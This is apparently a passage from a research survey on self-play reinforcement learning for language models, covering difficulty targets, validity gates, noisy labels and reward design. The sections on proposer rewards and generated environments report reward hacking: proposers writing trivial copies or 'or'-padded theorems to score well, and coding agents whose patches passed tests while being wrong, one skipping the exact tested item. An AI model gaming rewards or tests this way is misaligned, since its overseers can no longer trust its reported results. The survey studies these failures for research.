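The number of attempts at each problem also matters. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) calculates how many attempts contribute to learning by multiplying the number made by the chance of a mixed group. At a solve rate of 0.05, eight attempts give an average of 2.7 useful ones and 64 give about 62, so eight times as many attempts produce about 23 times as many useful ones. Problems with this solve rate are therefore a poor choice for a system that makes eight attempts but a reasonable one for a system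 that makes 64. The calculation covers only the supply of signal, and groups of 64 weren't enough to make the problems that Chen, He and Zhao studied learnable.

Only some of these findings apply to self-generated tasks. Sampling error still applies, and it matters more because a newly written task has no earlier attempts to add to the estimate. Tasks that appear only once also cannot accumulate the long records that Zhou and colleagues used. The results on hard problems transfer less well. In a checked collection of human-written problems, a low solve rate nearly always means that the problem is difficult, but a generated task may have a low or middling rate because its answer key is wrong or its wording is ambiguous.

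### Tests on generated tasks

The most direct comparison of target rates in self-play comes from *GASP*. Its goalposts are 146 real programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved in 100 attempts, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier relative, called a *lemma*. It then sees only the lemma and writes a harder version of it, called a *lift*. The rewards are

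lemma: [4p(1−p)]⁵ if p is between 0.3 and 0.7

lift: 10p · ((1−p)/0.9)⁹ if p is between 0.1 and 0.5

and −0.5 outside those ranges. The lemma reward peaks at 0.5 and the lift reward at 0.1.

As with Absolute Zero's reward, the proposer should aim for a higher solve rate than the lift formula suggests, because very hard tasks often produce no successes. With eight attempts per task, the best target is a true solve rate near 0.2. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) proves that its proposer reward and rewards of the form pᵃ(1−p)ᵇ always have a single best target strictly between 0 and 1.

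The researchers also tried replacing the two stages with a single stage whose reward peaked at either 0.3 or 0.1. They tested on 216 later programming problems and averaged the results over three runs, except for Absolute Zero, for which they used the published model.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
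| One stage, peak at 0.3 | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| One stage, peak at 0.1 | 17.1% | 33.4% |
| Two stages, peaks at 0.5 and 0.1 | 18.3% | 33.7% |

Aiming at 0.1 did slightly better than aiming at 0.3, but a percentage point on this test is only about two problems, and the researchers used the same test to pick each run's best checkpoint. The methods differed more on the goalposts. Over three runs, the two-stage method solved 11 of them at least once, while the single stage aimed at 0.1 solved two. This suggests that very hard tasks are more useful when the solver also gets medium ones that lead up to them. But the two-stage method also changes how the proposer writes the hard tasks, so the mixture of solve rates may not be the only cause.

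Other self-play tests give no more support to a target solve rate of exactly one half. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward, which favours harder tasks, with one that peaks at a solve rate of 0.5, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper concludes that R-Zero's success with a similar reward must have come from other parts of that system. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about videos, removing the reward for intermediate solve rates lowered the overall score by 0.9 points and the score for locating events in time by 1.75. This supports some control of difficulty, but the experiment didn't compare different target rates.

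Jiang and colleagues use the solve rate to set targets for the proposer rather than to reward it. The proposer gets a higher reward for optimisation problems in which the variables and constraints depend on one another, and this reward outperformed one based on the solve rate. Because the right amount of structure depends on the current solver, the system updates its structural targets to match the problems that the solver sometimes gets right.

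## Must tasks be well posed and their answers correct?

A solve rate is the share of attempts that match an answer key, so it means little if the key is wrong or the question has no single answer. Validity therefore comes first in the fifth view of quality. A task is *well posed* if its wording determines what counts as a right answer, and its key is *correct* if it contains that answer.

### The case for checking validity first

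On task C, the divisibility question, the solver gives the right answer, 200, in half of its attempts and makes its usual mistake, answering 266, in the other half. The table shows C with three different answer keys, and the ambiguous seating question D for comparison.

| Task | Answer key | Successes | p(1−p) | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 200 (correct) | 4/8 | 0.25 | Sound counting |
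| C | 266 (the solver's usual mistake) | 4/8 | 0.25 | The mistake |
| C | 250 (an arbitrary wrong number) | 0/8 | 0 | Nothing |
| D | 6 (one of two readings) | 4/8 | 0.25 | One reading of a vague sentence |

Three of the four rows get the highest possible learnability score, but only one of those three trains the solver to count. When the answer key contains 266, every advantage has the wrong sign. An arbitrary wrong number in the key does much less harm, because the solver never matches it.

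Filtering by solve rate can raise the share of bad tasks. Suppose a tenth of the proposer's tasks are ambiguous like D, and a filter keeps all of these but only 30% of the sound ones. Ambiguous tasks then make up 27% of the training set. More attempts per task wouldn't help, because the true solve rate on D is one half.

Yang and colleagues argue in their survey that a generated task can't support learning unless something can evaluate its outcome. If so, difficulty and variety are worth measuring only among tasks that have passed a validity check. Someone who judges experience by measured progress would disagree, and would accept unsound questions if training on them led to progress.

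### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the effect of the gate with the effect of the rewards. One 4-billion-parameter model played both roles. As proposer it wrote a Python function and an input, and as solver it predicted what the program would print. The researchers varied three things:

- With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal that the system could parse entered.
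- The solver's reward was either grounded, meaning 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise, or based on agreement. In the agreement version, an answer's reward was the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- The proposer's reward was one minus the solve rate. The system measured that rate against either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

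They repeated the experiment with a small invented language that has 15 operators and two integer variables. Each program is deterministic and returns a single integer, and the language was new to the model. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the invented language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Coding | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
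| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the coding experiments, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one that the interpreter graded, as long as the gate was on. Without the gate, the solver did poorly even when the interpreter graded it. Pu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the models on predicting inputs and on writing code.

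The results for the small language are less clear. Its test had 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so the score of 0.58 without a gate is indistinguishable from the 0.60 with one. Pu and colleagues say in their abstract that no reward is sufficient without the gate, but in this language the ungated solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting level. They explain that the language's interpreter already rules out ambiguous outputs, which is part of what the gate does.

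### Two routes to collapse

The solvers with agreement rewards collapsed because agreement is easier to increase than accuracy. Suppose nine of 16 attempts give one answer, four give another, and the remaining three all differ. The rewards are 0.56 for each of the nine, 0.25 for each of the four and 0.06 for each of the other three, with a mean of 0.39. Only the nine have a positive advantage, so training makes their answer more common whether or not it is right. Once all 16 attempts agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so learning stops.

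Pu and colleagues measure the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. With the gate, the gap stayed near zero. The likely reason is that correct traces of a working program all give the same output, while incorrect ones give different outputs. A program that crashes has no correct output, so rewarding agreement about it can only reinforce whatever answer the solver already tends to give.

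The solvers with grounded rewards failed for another reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time. The answer key records the order from one run, so a solver that understands the program perfectly may still fail. The proposer's reward encourages such programs. The formula, as Pu and colleagues write it, doesn't exclude tasks that the solver never solves, so an unpredictable program can earn the maximum reward.

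Among the ungated coding runs with agreement rewards, the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward drew on the interpreter, which provides the true answers. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They argue that this proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's attempts agree most easily, whether or not they are correct.

This explanation is doubtful. With the gate on, every program was clean in this sense, and the solver reached 0.67 with the same pair of rewards. In the small language, the solver also ended up better with the informed proposer (0.38) than without it (0.18). The faster collapse may be real, but its cause is still unknown.

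### How much can a gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failing programs through. They rewarded the solver for agreement and based the proposer's reward on its own claims. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

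On a broader test, the damage appeared only at a higher leak rate. The average over several kinds of problem was 0.329 at a leak rate of 40%, slightly above its level before training, and did not fall below that level until 70%. Anyone who tracked only this average would have missed the solver's total collapse on the task it was practising.

The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and what the proposer writes. At a 5% leak rate, bad programs make up about 5% of those admitted if half of the proposer's programs are bad, and 31% if nine in ten are.

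A 5% leak isn't reliably safe either. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy was 0.42 at step 450 and 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 under a strict gate. The same leak had barely lowered accuracy when it was there from the start. Why a later leak should be worse is unclear, and ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the difference.

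A strict gate can leave the solver short of new tasks, and letting the gate leak doesn't seem to help. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored tasks. Leaks of up to 20% didn't increase the share that entered. Pu and colleagues conclude that most proposals were the wrong difficulty for the solver, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks instead of loosening the gate.

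Theory had suggested more tolerance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies faulty verifiers with the quantity

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. In theory, errors should mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero. Pu and colleagues set J to one minus the leak rate, which gives 0.6 for the run that collapsed at a 40% leak rate. They infer that self-play amplifies errors, because bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because their J describes how well the gate sorts programs, while the theory concerns how well a verifier judges answers. In these runs, answers were judged by the solver's agreement with itself.

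### Answers chosen by majority vote

Most subjects have no interpreter that can check answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers to each question, uses the most common one as the answer key, and keeps the question if between three and seven answers match it. The lower limit removes many ill-posed questions, because their answers tend to vary widely. Without the filter, the solver's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. Some of that drop may come from training on easy questions, which the filter also removes.

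The upper limit makes the labels worse because it discards the questions on which eight or more attempts agree, where the vote is most trustworthy. Voting also fails when the solver keeps making the same mistake. If the solver gives the correct answer to C, 200, 40% of the time and otherwise gives 266, ten attempts produce a majority for 266 in 63% of cases, a majority for 200 in only 17%, and a tie in the rest.

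Taking GPT-4o's answers as the truth, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check, with Gemini as the judge, covered four rounds and three model sizes. The table shows those figures beside each solver's average score on mathematics tests.

| Round | 0.6B: labels correct | 0.6B: score | 1.7B: labels correct | 1.7B: score | 4B: labels correct | 4B: score |
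|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 16.8 | n/a | 32.7 | n/a | 42.6 |
| 1 | 70.6% | 27.4 | 69.4% | 39.2 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 27.2 | 55.2% | 39.2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 50.8% | 25.1 | 52.2% | 37.0 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 44.0% | 25.2 | 45.2% | 38.3 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The judges put the 4B model's third-round labels at 63% and 49%, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both found a steep fall.

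Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. They point out that the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the largest kept improving at 48.8%. But each figure comes from the model's best round, and the decline came in the next round, when the labels were worse. Scores first dropped by more than a point when 51%, 52% and 42% of the labels were right for the small, medium and large models, which is a much narrower range. Wrong labels can't be the only cause, since the medium model recovered a little in round 4 with even worse labels. The repetition in R-Zero's questions is another likely cause.

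One model that played both roles did worse. Its labels were 63% correct in the first round and 33% in the third, and its score fell from the first round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

R-Zero is not the only system whose labels become less accurate. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority labels from a 7-billion-parameter model were only 35% correct by the fifth round, and attributes this to harder questions. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) supports that explanation, since the labels its solver gave to a fixed pool of existing problems became more accurate over three rounds. Voting becomes more accurate as the solver improves if the problems stay the same, but less accurate when a proposer keeps looking for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

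### How much do wrong labels hurt?

Some earlier experiments suggested that models could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a dataset behind that claim and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than when it was trained on correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

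The same model had produced the wrong answers, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high on them as on the correct answers. Anyone who chose between the two datasets by training reward would have chosen the one with wrong answers. Given several attempts per problem, the model also solved fewer problems than before training.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a milder conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and added random errors to its rewards. Error rates of up to 20% lowered its score by less than a point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about two points, although the confidence intervals include larger losses.

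The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found that performance fell by only 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong. The effect also depends on the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors during training, so the mistakes on any one problem partly cancel, while a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer each time. Majority voting produces this second, more harmful kind of error, and more than half of R-Zero's labels were wrong by its fourth round.

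### Faults in generated environments

Tasks for agents can go wrong in more ways, because the agent works inside software that may be broken. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 websites that a language model had generated for training, with 6,842 tasks between them. The average site had 12.4 faults, such as broken links, placeholder text, contradictory details across pages, and missing controls. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Missing controls and steps were among the rarer faults but the most likely to block a task.

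After a program had checked and repaired the sites, 94.8% of the tasks could be completed, and agents trained on them did better on three outside benchmarks. The benchmark gain is better evidence than the 94.8%, which partly reflects the program's stopping rule, since it keeps working until it finds a route through every task.

A filter can remove impossible tasks because their solve rate is zero, but tests that accept bad work are harder to spot. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied the data behind two open coding agents, where every attempt had passed its task's tests. He compared 873 attempts from one dataset with the reference fixes they differed from, running both versions of the code. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the task describes. A language model judged most of these differences harmless, but it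 classed 6.9% of the 873 attempts as wrong fixes. It did the same for 5.4% of 485 attempts in the other dataset. One patch skipped the exact item that the test checked.

The reference can also be wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the written task more closely than the reference did. No person checked any of these verdicts. Rajan also cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points, so having a few per cent of rewards wrong may do little damage when the tasks are fixed.

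*ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 environments. One had a wrong expected value, and five more required formatting details that the instructions never mentioned, such as the order of the keys in a file. With so few environments, the true share with either fault could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The reference solution passed in all nine audited environments that every agent had failed, so a solve rate of zero didn't mean that a task was broken.

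Flaky tests, which can pass a piece of work on one run and fail it on another, can go undetected when a check uses only two runs. If a program prints an unusual result one time in ten, Pu and colleagues' two runs will match 82% of the time, and even ten runs would all match 35% of the time.

Thorough checking takes a lot of computing. For *RSI-Forge* (2026), language models built 180 research environments, and 79% needed repairs before they were accepted. A fifth still needed repairs at the final end-to-end test. The median environment took 170 million tokens to build.

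### Why did SOAR's wrong answers help?

SOAR is the main evidence that validity matters less than all this suggests. Only about a third of its saved questions had correct answers, yet training on them roughly doubled the share of hard problems the solver could solve in 32 attempts. One of its questions asks for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) and gives the answer 2, although there is no equation to solve. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a coherent question matters more than a correct answer.

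Their error counts partly support this. Rewarding the proposer for the solver's progress cut the share of ambiguous questions from 42% to 21%, but arithmetic errors in the answers rose from 24% to 29%. The solver also learned more from SOAR's saved questions than from the learnability proposer's, and coherence can't explain that difference because the two sets were about equally well posed.

Well-posed questions may help largely because they make correct labels easier to get. In the gated runs with agreement rewards, the solver learned even though its reward never used the true output, which looks like stronger evidence for prioritizing well-posed questions. But the gap between agreement and accuracy stayed near zero in those runs, so the rewards were mostly right anyway.

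Where the wrong answers come from may matter more. SOAR's proposer writes both the question and the answer, so the solver's answers don't affect the key. If the solver rarely makes the same mistake as the proposer, a wrong key acts like the 250 in the example of task C, and the solver learns almost nothing from it. Most of the learning would then come from about 42 of every 128 questions, and the rest would waste computing without doing much harm. This is plausible because Sundaram and colleagues found that 64 questions worked about as well on average as 128, though less consistently. R-Zero's wrong labels, by contrast, are always answers that the solver gives often, like 266.

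Partial credit is a less likely explanation. SOAR's solver earns a small reward for putting any answer in a box, so it could learn something even from a nonsensical question. But the solvers that trained only on the hard problems earned the same reward and improved much less.

The length of training may also matter. On MATH, SOAR's solvers trained for only 64 steps on generated questions. The ungated solvers with agreement rewards took about 200 steps to reach total agreement, and the late leak took about 300 steps to do visible damage. SOAR's solvers may have stopped training before any harm appeared. Short training can't be the full explanation, because the HARP runs mixed generated questions with real ones throughout and also improved.

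The remaining difference is those real problems. SOAR's solvers trained on hard problems with trustworthy answers, which could correct bad habits, and its proposer received no reward for questions that didn't help with such problems. R-Zero provides some support for this idea. When Huang and colleagues followed two rounds of R-Zero with training on human-labelled problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3, compared with 49.0 for the human-labelled problems alone. The two rounds helped even though many of their labels were wrong. With a third round, the average fell to 49.6.

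One experiment could separate these explanations. It would take SOAR's well-posed questions and train fresh solvers on four versions that differ only in the answer key:

1. SOAR's original answers.
2. Corrected answers.
3. Wrong answers that the solver almost never gives.
4. The solver's own most common wrong answers.

Only some solvers in each group would also train on the real hard problems. Training would last 64 steps for some solvers and several hundred for others. Another group would use the ill-posed questions, both in their original form and rewritten to have a definite answer.

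If correct answers don't matter, the corrected version should do no better than the original. If the source of the errors matters, the solver's own mistakes should do far more damage than wrong answers it never gives. If real problems protect the solver, that damage should appear mainly in the groups without them. SOAR's scores vary by about 5 points from run to run, so detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 16 runs per version in each setting. Those 16 runs need roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, so testing all four versions in all four settings would need about 25,000, as much computing as 13 to 16 runs of SOAR.

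## What happens when the proposer is trained on the score?

A flawed score does more harm as a reward than as a filter, because a reward changes what the proposer writes.

Suppose an untrained proposer writes clean theorems 99% of the time, and 20% of them have an intermediate solve rate. The other 1% of its theorems are convoluted and have no training value, but 60% of those have an intermediate solve rate. If a filter keeps every theorem with an intermediate rate, about 3% of the training set will be convoluted, which does little harm. If the proposer is instead trained with a reward of 1 for each theorem with an intermediate rate, the average reward is 0.2 for clean theorems and 0.6 for convoluted ones. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each style by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, convoluted theorems make up 55% of the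 output after 12 rounds and 97% after 20.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The failure requires only that some worthless kind of task score well more reliably than good tasks do. Such tasks can be so rare at first that nobody notices them.

### Trivial tasks in Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues tried to make Absolute Zero's coding tasks harder by telling the proposer, about half the time, to build its new program f out of one to three earlier ones. They expected programs to become more complex as they accumulated. A filter rejected any program that didn't use all the earlier ones it had been given, but the proposer often just returned the output of an earlier program g unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x).

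Such a program passes the filter but is no harder than g. The difficulty reward doesn't discourage it either, because the solve rate should be about the same as for g. The researchers suggested using the Python interpreter to detect and penalise these copies, but left that for later work. A proposer could get around that check by writing a program that returns g(x) + 1.

This was a side experiment, and the main version of Absolute Zero doesn't ask for composed programs. Some of the proposer's programs contained global variables that gave away the answer, but performance fell when Zhao and colleagues removed them. They suggest that the solver still has to reason when the answer is present, and that the proposer learns poorly if the system alters its programs before scoring them.

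### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for much longer than earlier work, generating over 6 billion tokens, and found that the proposer's tasks got worse. Their targets were the 3,323 Lean theorems described earlier, most of them translated automatically from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in Lean. Separate copies of it served as the solver, the proposer and the *Guide*, which judges the proposer's theorems.

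Each round has four steps:

1. For every target the solver has not yet proved, the proposer sees the target and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide rates each new theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
4. The solver trains on correct proofs of theorems with a solve rate of one half or less, and the proposer trains on its reward.

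The proposer's reward for a theorem is

(1 − solve rate) × Guide score

The first factor is set to zero if all eight attempts fail, or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The second is

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, while redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. The score can't fall below zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero automatically. Here are three invented theorems, each proved in two of eight attempts:

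| Theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma with one clear conclusion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Same branch of mathematics, muddled statement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Related, but concludes "A or B or C or D" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the Guide, all three would earn 0.75.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of the proposer's theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the targets. The theorems that the solver trained on were still true, since Lean had accepted proofs of them, and still of intermediate difficulty. The solver also had far more of them to train on than with the Guide, yet it proved fewer targets.

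Adding "or" is probably an easy way to earn the reward because "A or B or C" is true if any one part is. A proposer can make a theorem harder by combining a provable clause with unprovable ones, without any new mathematics. The solver then practises finding the right clause, which helps little with targets that rarely contain an "or".

### What the Guide and the targets contributed

The researchers compared the full method with three reduced versions and with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The percentages are extrapolated estimates of the share of targets the solver would eventually prove.

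| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Guide | Proposer trains | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Below "no Guide", above targets alone |
| No link to targets | No | No | Yes | No better than targets alone |

The difference between 67.1% and 65.5% is about 53 theorems. Leaving out the last 30% of training lowered the full method's estimated ceiling by 1.6%, so the gap is close to the error in the estimate. The full method was ahead throughout training, so the Guide probably helps, but the evidence for a large long-run benefit is weak.

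Showing the proposer unsolved targets mattered more. The "no Guide" and "no link" versions both train the proposer on the solve rate alone and differ mainly in whether it sees a target. Without targets, the proposer wrote many theorems at the right difficulty, but training on them gave the solver no advantage over training on the targets alone.

Training the proposer without a Guide also worked better than freezing it, because the solver soon exhausted a frozen proposer's tasks. The trained proposer's output changed most noticeably after about 4 million generated attempts and tasks. Its earlier theorems may have helped the solver enough to outweigh the later bad ones.

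The proposer can also lose almost all its reward without exploiting anything. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group, the solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical. Solve rates bunched at 0 and 1, where the proposer's reward is zero, so the proposer had almost nothing to learn from. Self-play then reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play.

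After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per target. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, so the comparison doesn't show that it would prove new theorems better.

The hardest targets are the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved in 4 million generations. Self-play proved almost 10% of them in 8 million. The comparison favors self-play, because the baseline scores zero on this group by definition and a second run of it would probably prove a few. Even so, self-play made steady progress on these theorems from the start, which fits the idea that related, easier theorems can lead to a proof of the target.

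### A proposer that chases a moving target

*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) gives a different reason why self-play goes wrong. The proposer learns from the current solver's solve rate, but the solver then changes, so what the proposer learned may be out of date.

Their model has one dimension. A question has difficulty τ, the solver has ability φ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ))

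If the ability equals the difficulty, p is 0.5. The proposer's reward is −|p − 0.5|, which is highest at that point.

Suppose φ = 0 and the proposer's questions all have difficulty 0.2. The solver succeeds 45% of the time, so the questions are slightly too hard for the 50% target, and the proposer takes a small step down to 0.15. Meanwhile the solver trains and its ability rises to 0.5. It would now succeed on 57.4% of the old questions and 58.7% of the new ones. Both sets are too easy, and the proposer's step moved the success rate further from the target.

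Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens if the following conditions hold:

- The proposer's questions cluster tightly around one difficulty.
- They are too hard for the current solver, but by less than the amount its ability is about to rise.
- The proposer takes one sufficiently small step.

The result also covers the mirror image, where the solver gets worse and the questions are slightly too easy.

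The second condition is restrictive. If the difficulty were 1 instead of 0.2, the questions would still be too hard after the solver improved to 0.5, so the proposer would be right to make them easier. If the difficulty were −0.2, the proposer would make them harder, which would also be right. The reversal happens only when the difficulty lies between the solver's ability before and after a single improvement.

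Real systems often train the proposer for several steps before updating the solver. Yu and colleagues train the proposer for five steps and then the solver for ten, and say that a single update hardly changes the solver's ability. In R-Zero, the proposer trains against a frozen solver and then writes questions for that same solver to train on, so the questions should suit the solver as it is before that training, not after. An outdated direction then only gives the proposer a slightly worse starting point for its next phase.

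The theorem also doesn't show that the errors grow. Suppose the proposer reaches the 50% point in every phase, and the solver's ability then rises by 0.5. The solve rate goes from 50% to 62% during each solver phase and returns to 50% after the next proposer phase, so the gap stays the same size. Simultaneous updates are more prone to the problem, but each error is small if the steps are small.

Fan and colleagues support the theory by rerunning R-Zero and testing each round's questions on the solvers from every round. Difficulty rose and fell between rounds. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for all the solvers, and the fifth's were harder again. The solvers' average accuracy on the questions meant for them was 44%, which the researchers treat as missing the 50% target. But they measured accuracy against answers from DeepSeek-3.2, while R-Zero's target is 50% agreement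 with a majority vote. Because many of those votes are wrong, a proposer could meet that target exactly and still produce an accuracy below 50%.

R-Diverse also couples the two roles, but its questions stayed close to the 50% target in every round. Coupling the roles may contribute to R-Zero's swings, but it doesn't make them inevitable.

The model can't explain the "or" theorems at all. Difficulty is its only dimension, so all questions of the same difficulty are equally good, and a proposer can't raise its reward with worthless ones. The model describes a proposer that misses its target, but Bailey and colleagues' proposer hit the target with theorems that didn't help.

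### Is a better score enough?

One response to these failures is to improve the score while keeping the loop self-contained. A score computed from the model's own outputs needs no collection of problems or documents, and the person running the system doesn't have to decide in advance which tasks matter. Many exploits are also easy to detect once someone knows about them, since a program can count the "or"s in a theorem or the words in a question.

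Wang and colleagues argue that measures of a single component, such as the variance of rewards, miss problems elsewhere in the loop, and that correcting one stage can make another worse. They propose measuring the information gain between rounds instead. Stopping training when that gain runs out prevented most of the decline, but it doesn't let the solver keep improving. They suggest outside data as an option for further training.

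Adding terms to the reward has had mixed results. R-Diverse's memory of earlier questions reduced repetition, but Zhao and colleagues tried two extra rewards for variety in Absolute Zero and saw no significant difference in performance. In R-Zero, Yu and colleagues found that the variety of two-word sequences fell sharply in the first 50 steps and then recovered. The questions also became much longer during the recovery, and longer questions naturally contain more distinct two-word sequences. A fixed model found the questions harder too, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to length. This is plausible, but they didn't test shortened versions of the same questions. A limit on length would stop this behaviour, but the proposer might then find another way to raise the score.

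*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposing view, that self-improvement tends to degrade when one family of models produces the training targets, the evidence and the judgements, with no independent signal of correctness. This objection doesn't apply to games and formal proofs, because their rules stay fixed however much of the experience a model generates.

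Bailey and colleagues' results show that independent checking isn't enough to make the proposer's theorems useful. Lean verified every proof in all their runs, including the one where the theorems were useless for the targets. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is worth proving. The unsolved targets gave the proposer some information about which ones were, as do GASP's goalposts and SOAR's target problems.

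### Documents and human examples

When there are no target problems, documents can supply new material and answers. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives its proposer passages from 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver, which is the same model, has to answer without seeing the passage.

Over 640 training steps, the scores of four base models rose by 5.7 to 11.9 points. The proposer and solver both improved, as expected. When Liu and colleagues tested a fixed solver on questions from later proposers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested later solvers on a fixed proposer's questions, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. Freezing the proposer reduced the gains, as did removing the documents.

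SPICE's reward can still be exploited. It counts any correctly formatted question as valid, without checking that the passage supports the answer or that anyone could work it out without the passage. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four years appears in a document the solver has never seen. A guess has a one in four chance of being right, and if two of eight guesses are right, the proposer earns 0.82 out of 1. The paper doesn't report that this happened, but a reward based on variance is the same whether the solver guessed or partly understood, as long as it got the same number of answers right.

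R-Few, built by Yu and colleagues, instead uses a small amount of human data, either 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes up to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions, all with solve rates between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper's text also describes a reward for resembling the human examples, but its formula and algorithm leave this reward out, so the examples in the prompt may be the only thing keeping the proposer's questions close to the human ones.

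In DARC, Fan and colleagues first train a proposer to write document-based questions that a fixed solver would get right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Because the solver is fixed, the proposer's target doesn't change during training. They then freeze the proposer and train the solver on its questions, from easy to hard. To get the answers, they have a copy of the solver read the source document and answer each question several times, then take the majority answer.

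The table shows averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two base models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. General-Reasoner is an ordinary reinforcement-learning system trained on all of WebInstruct.

| System | Outside material | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE, original scores | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
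| SPICE, rerun for DARC | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| DARC | Documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
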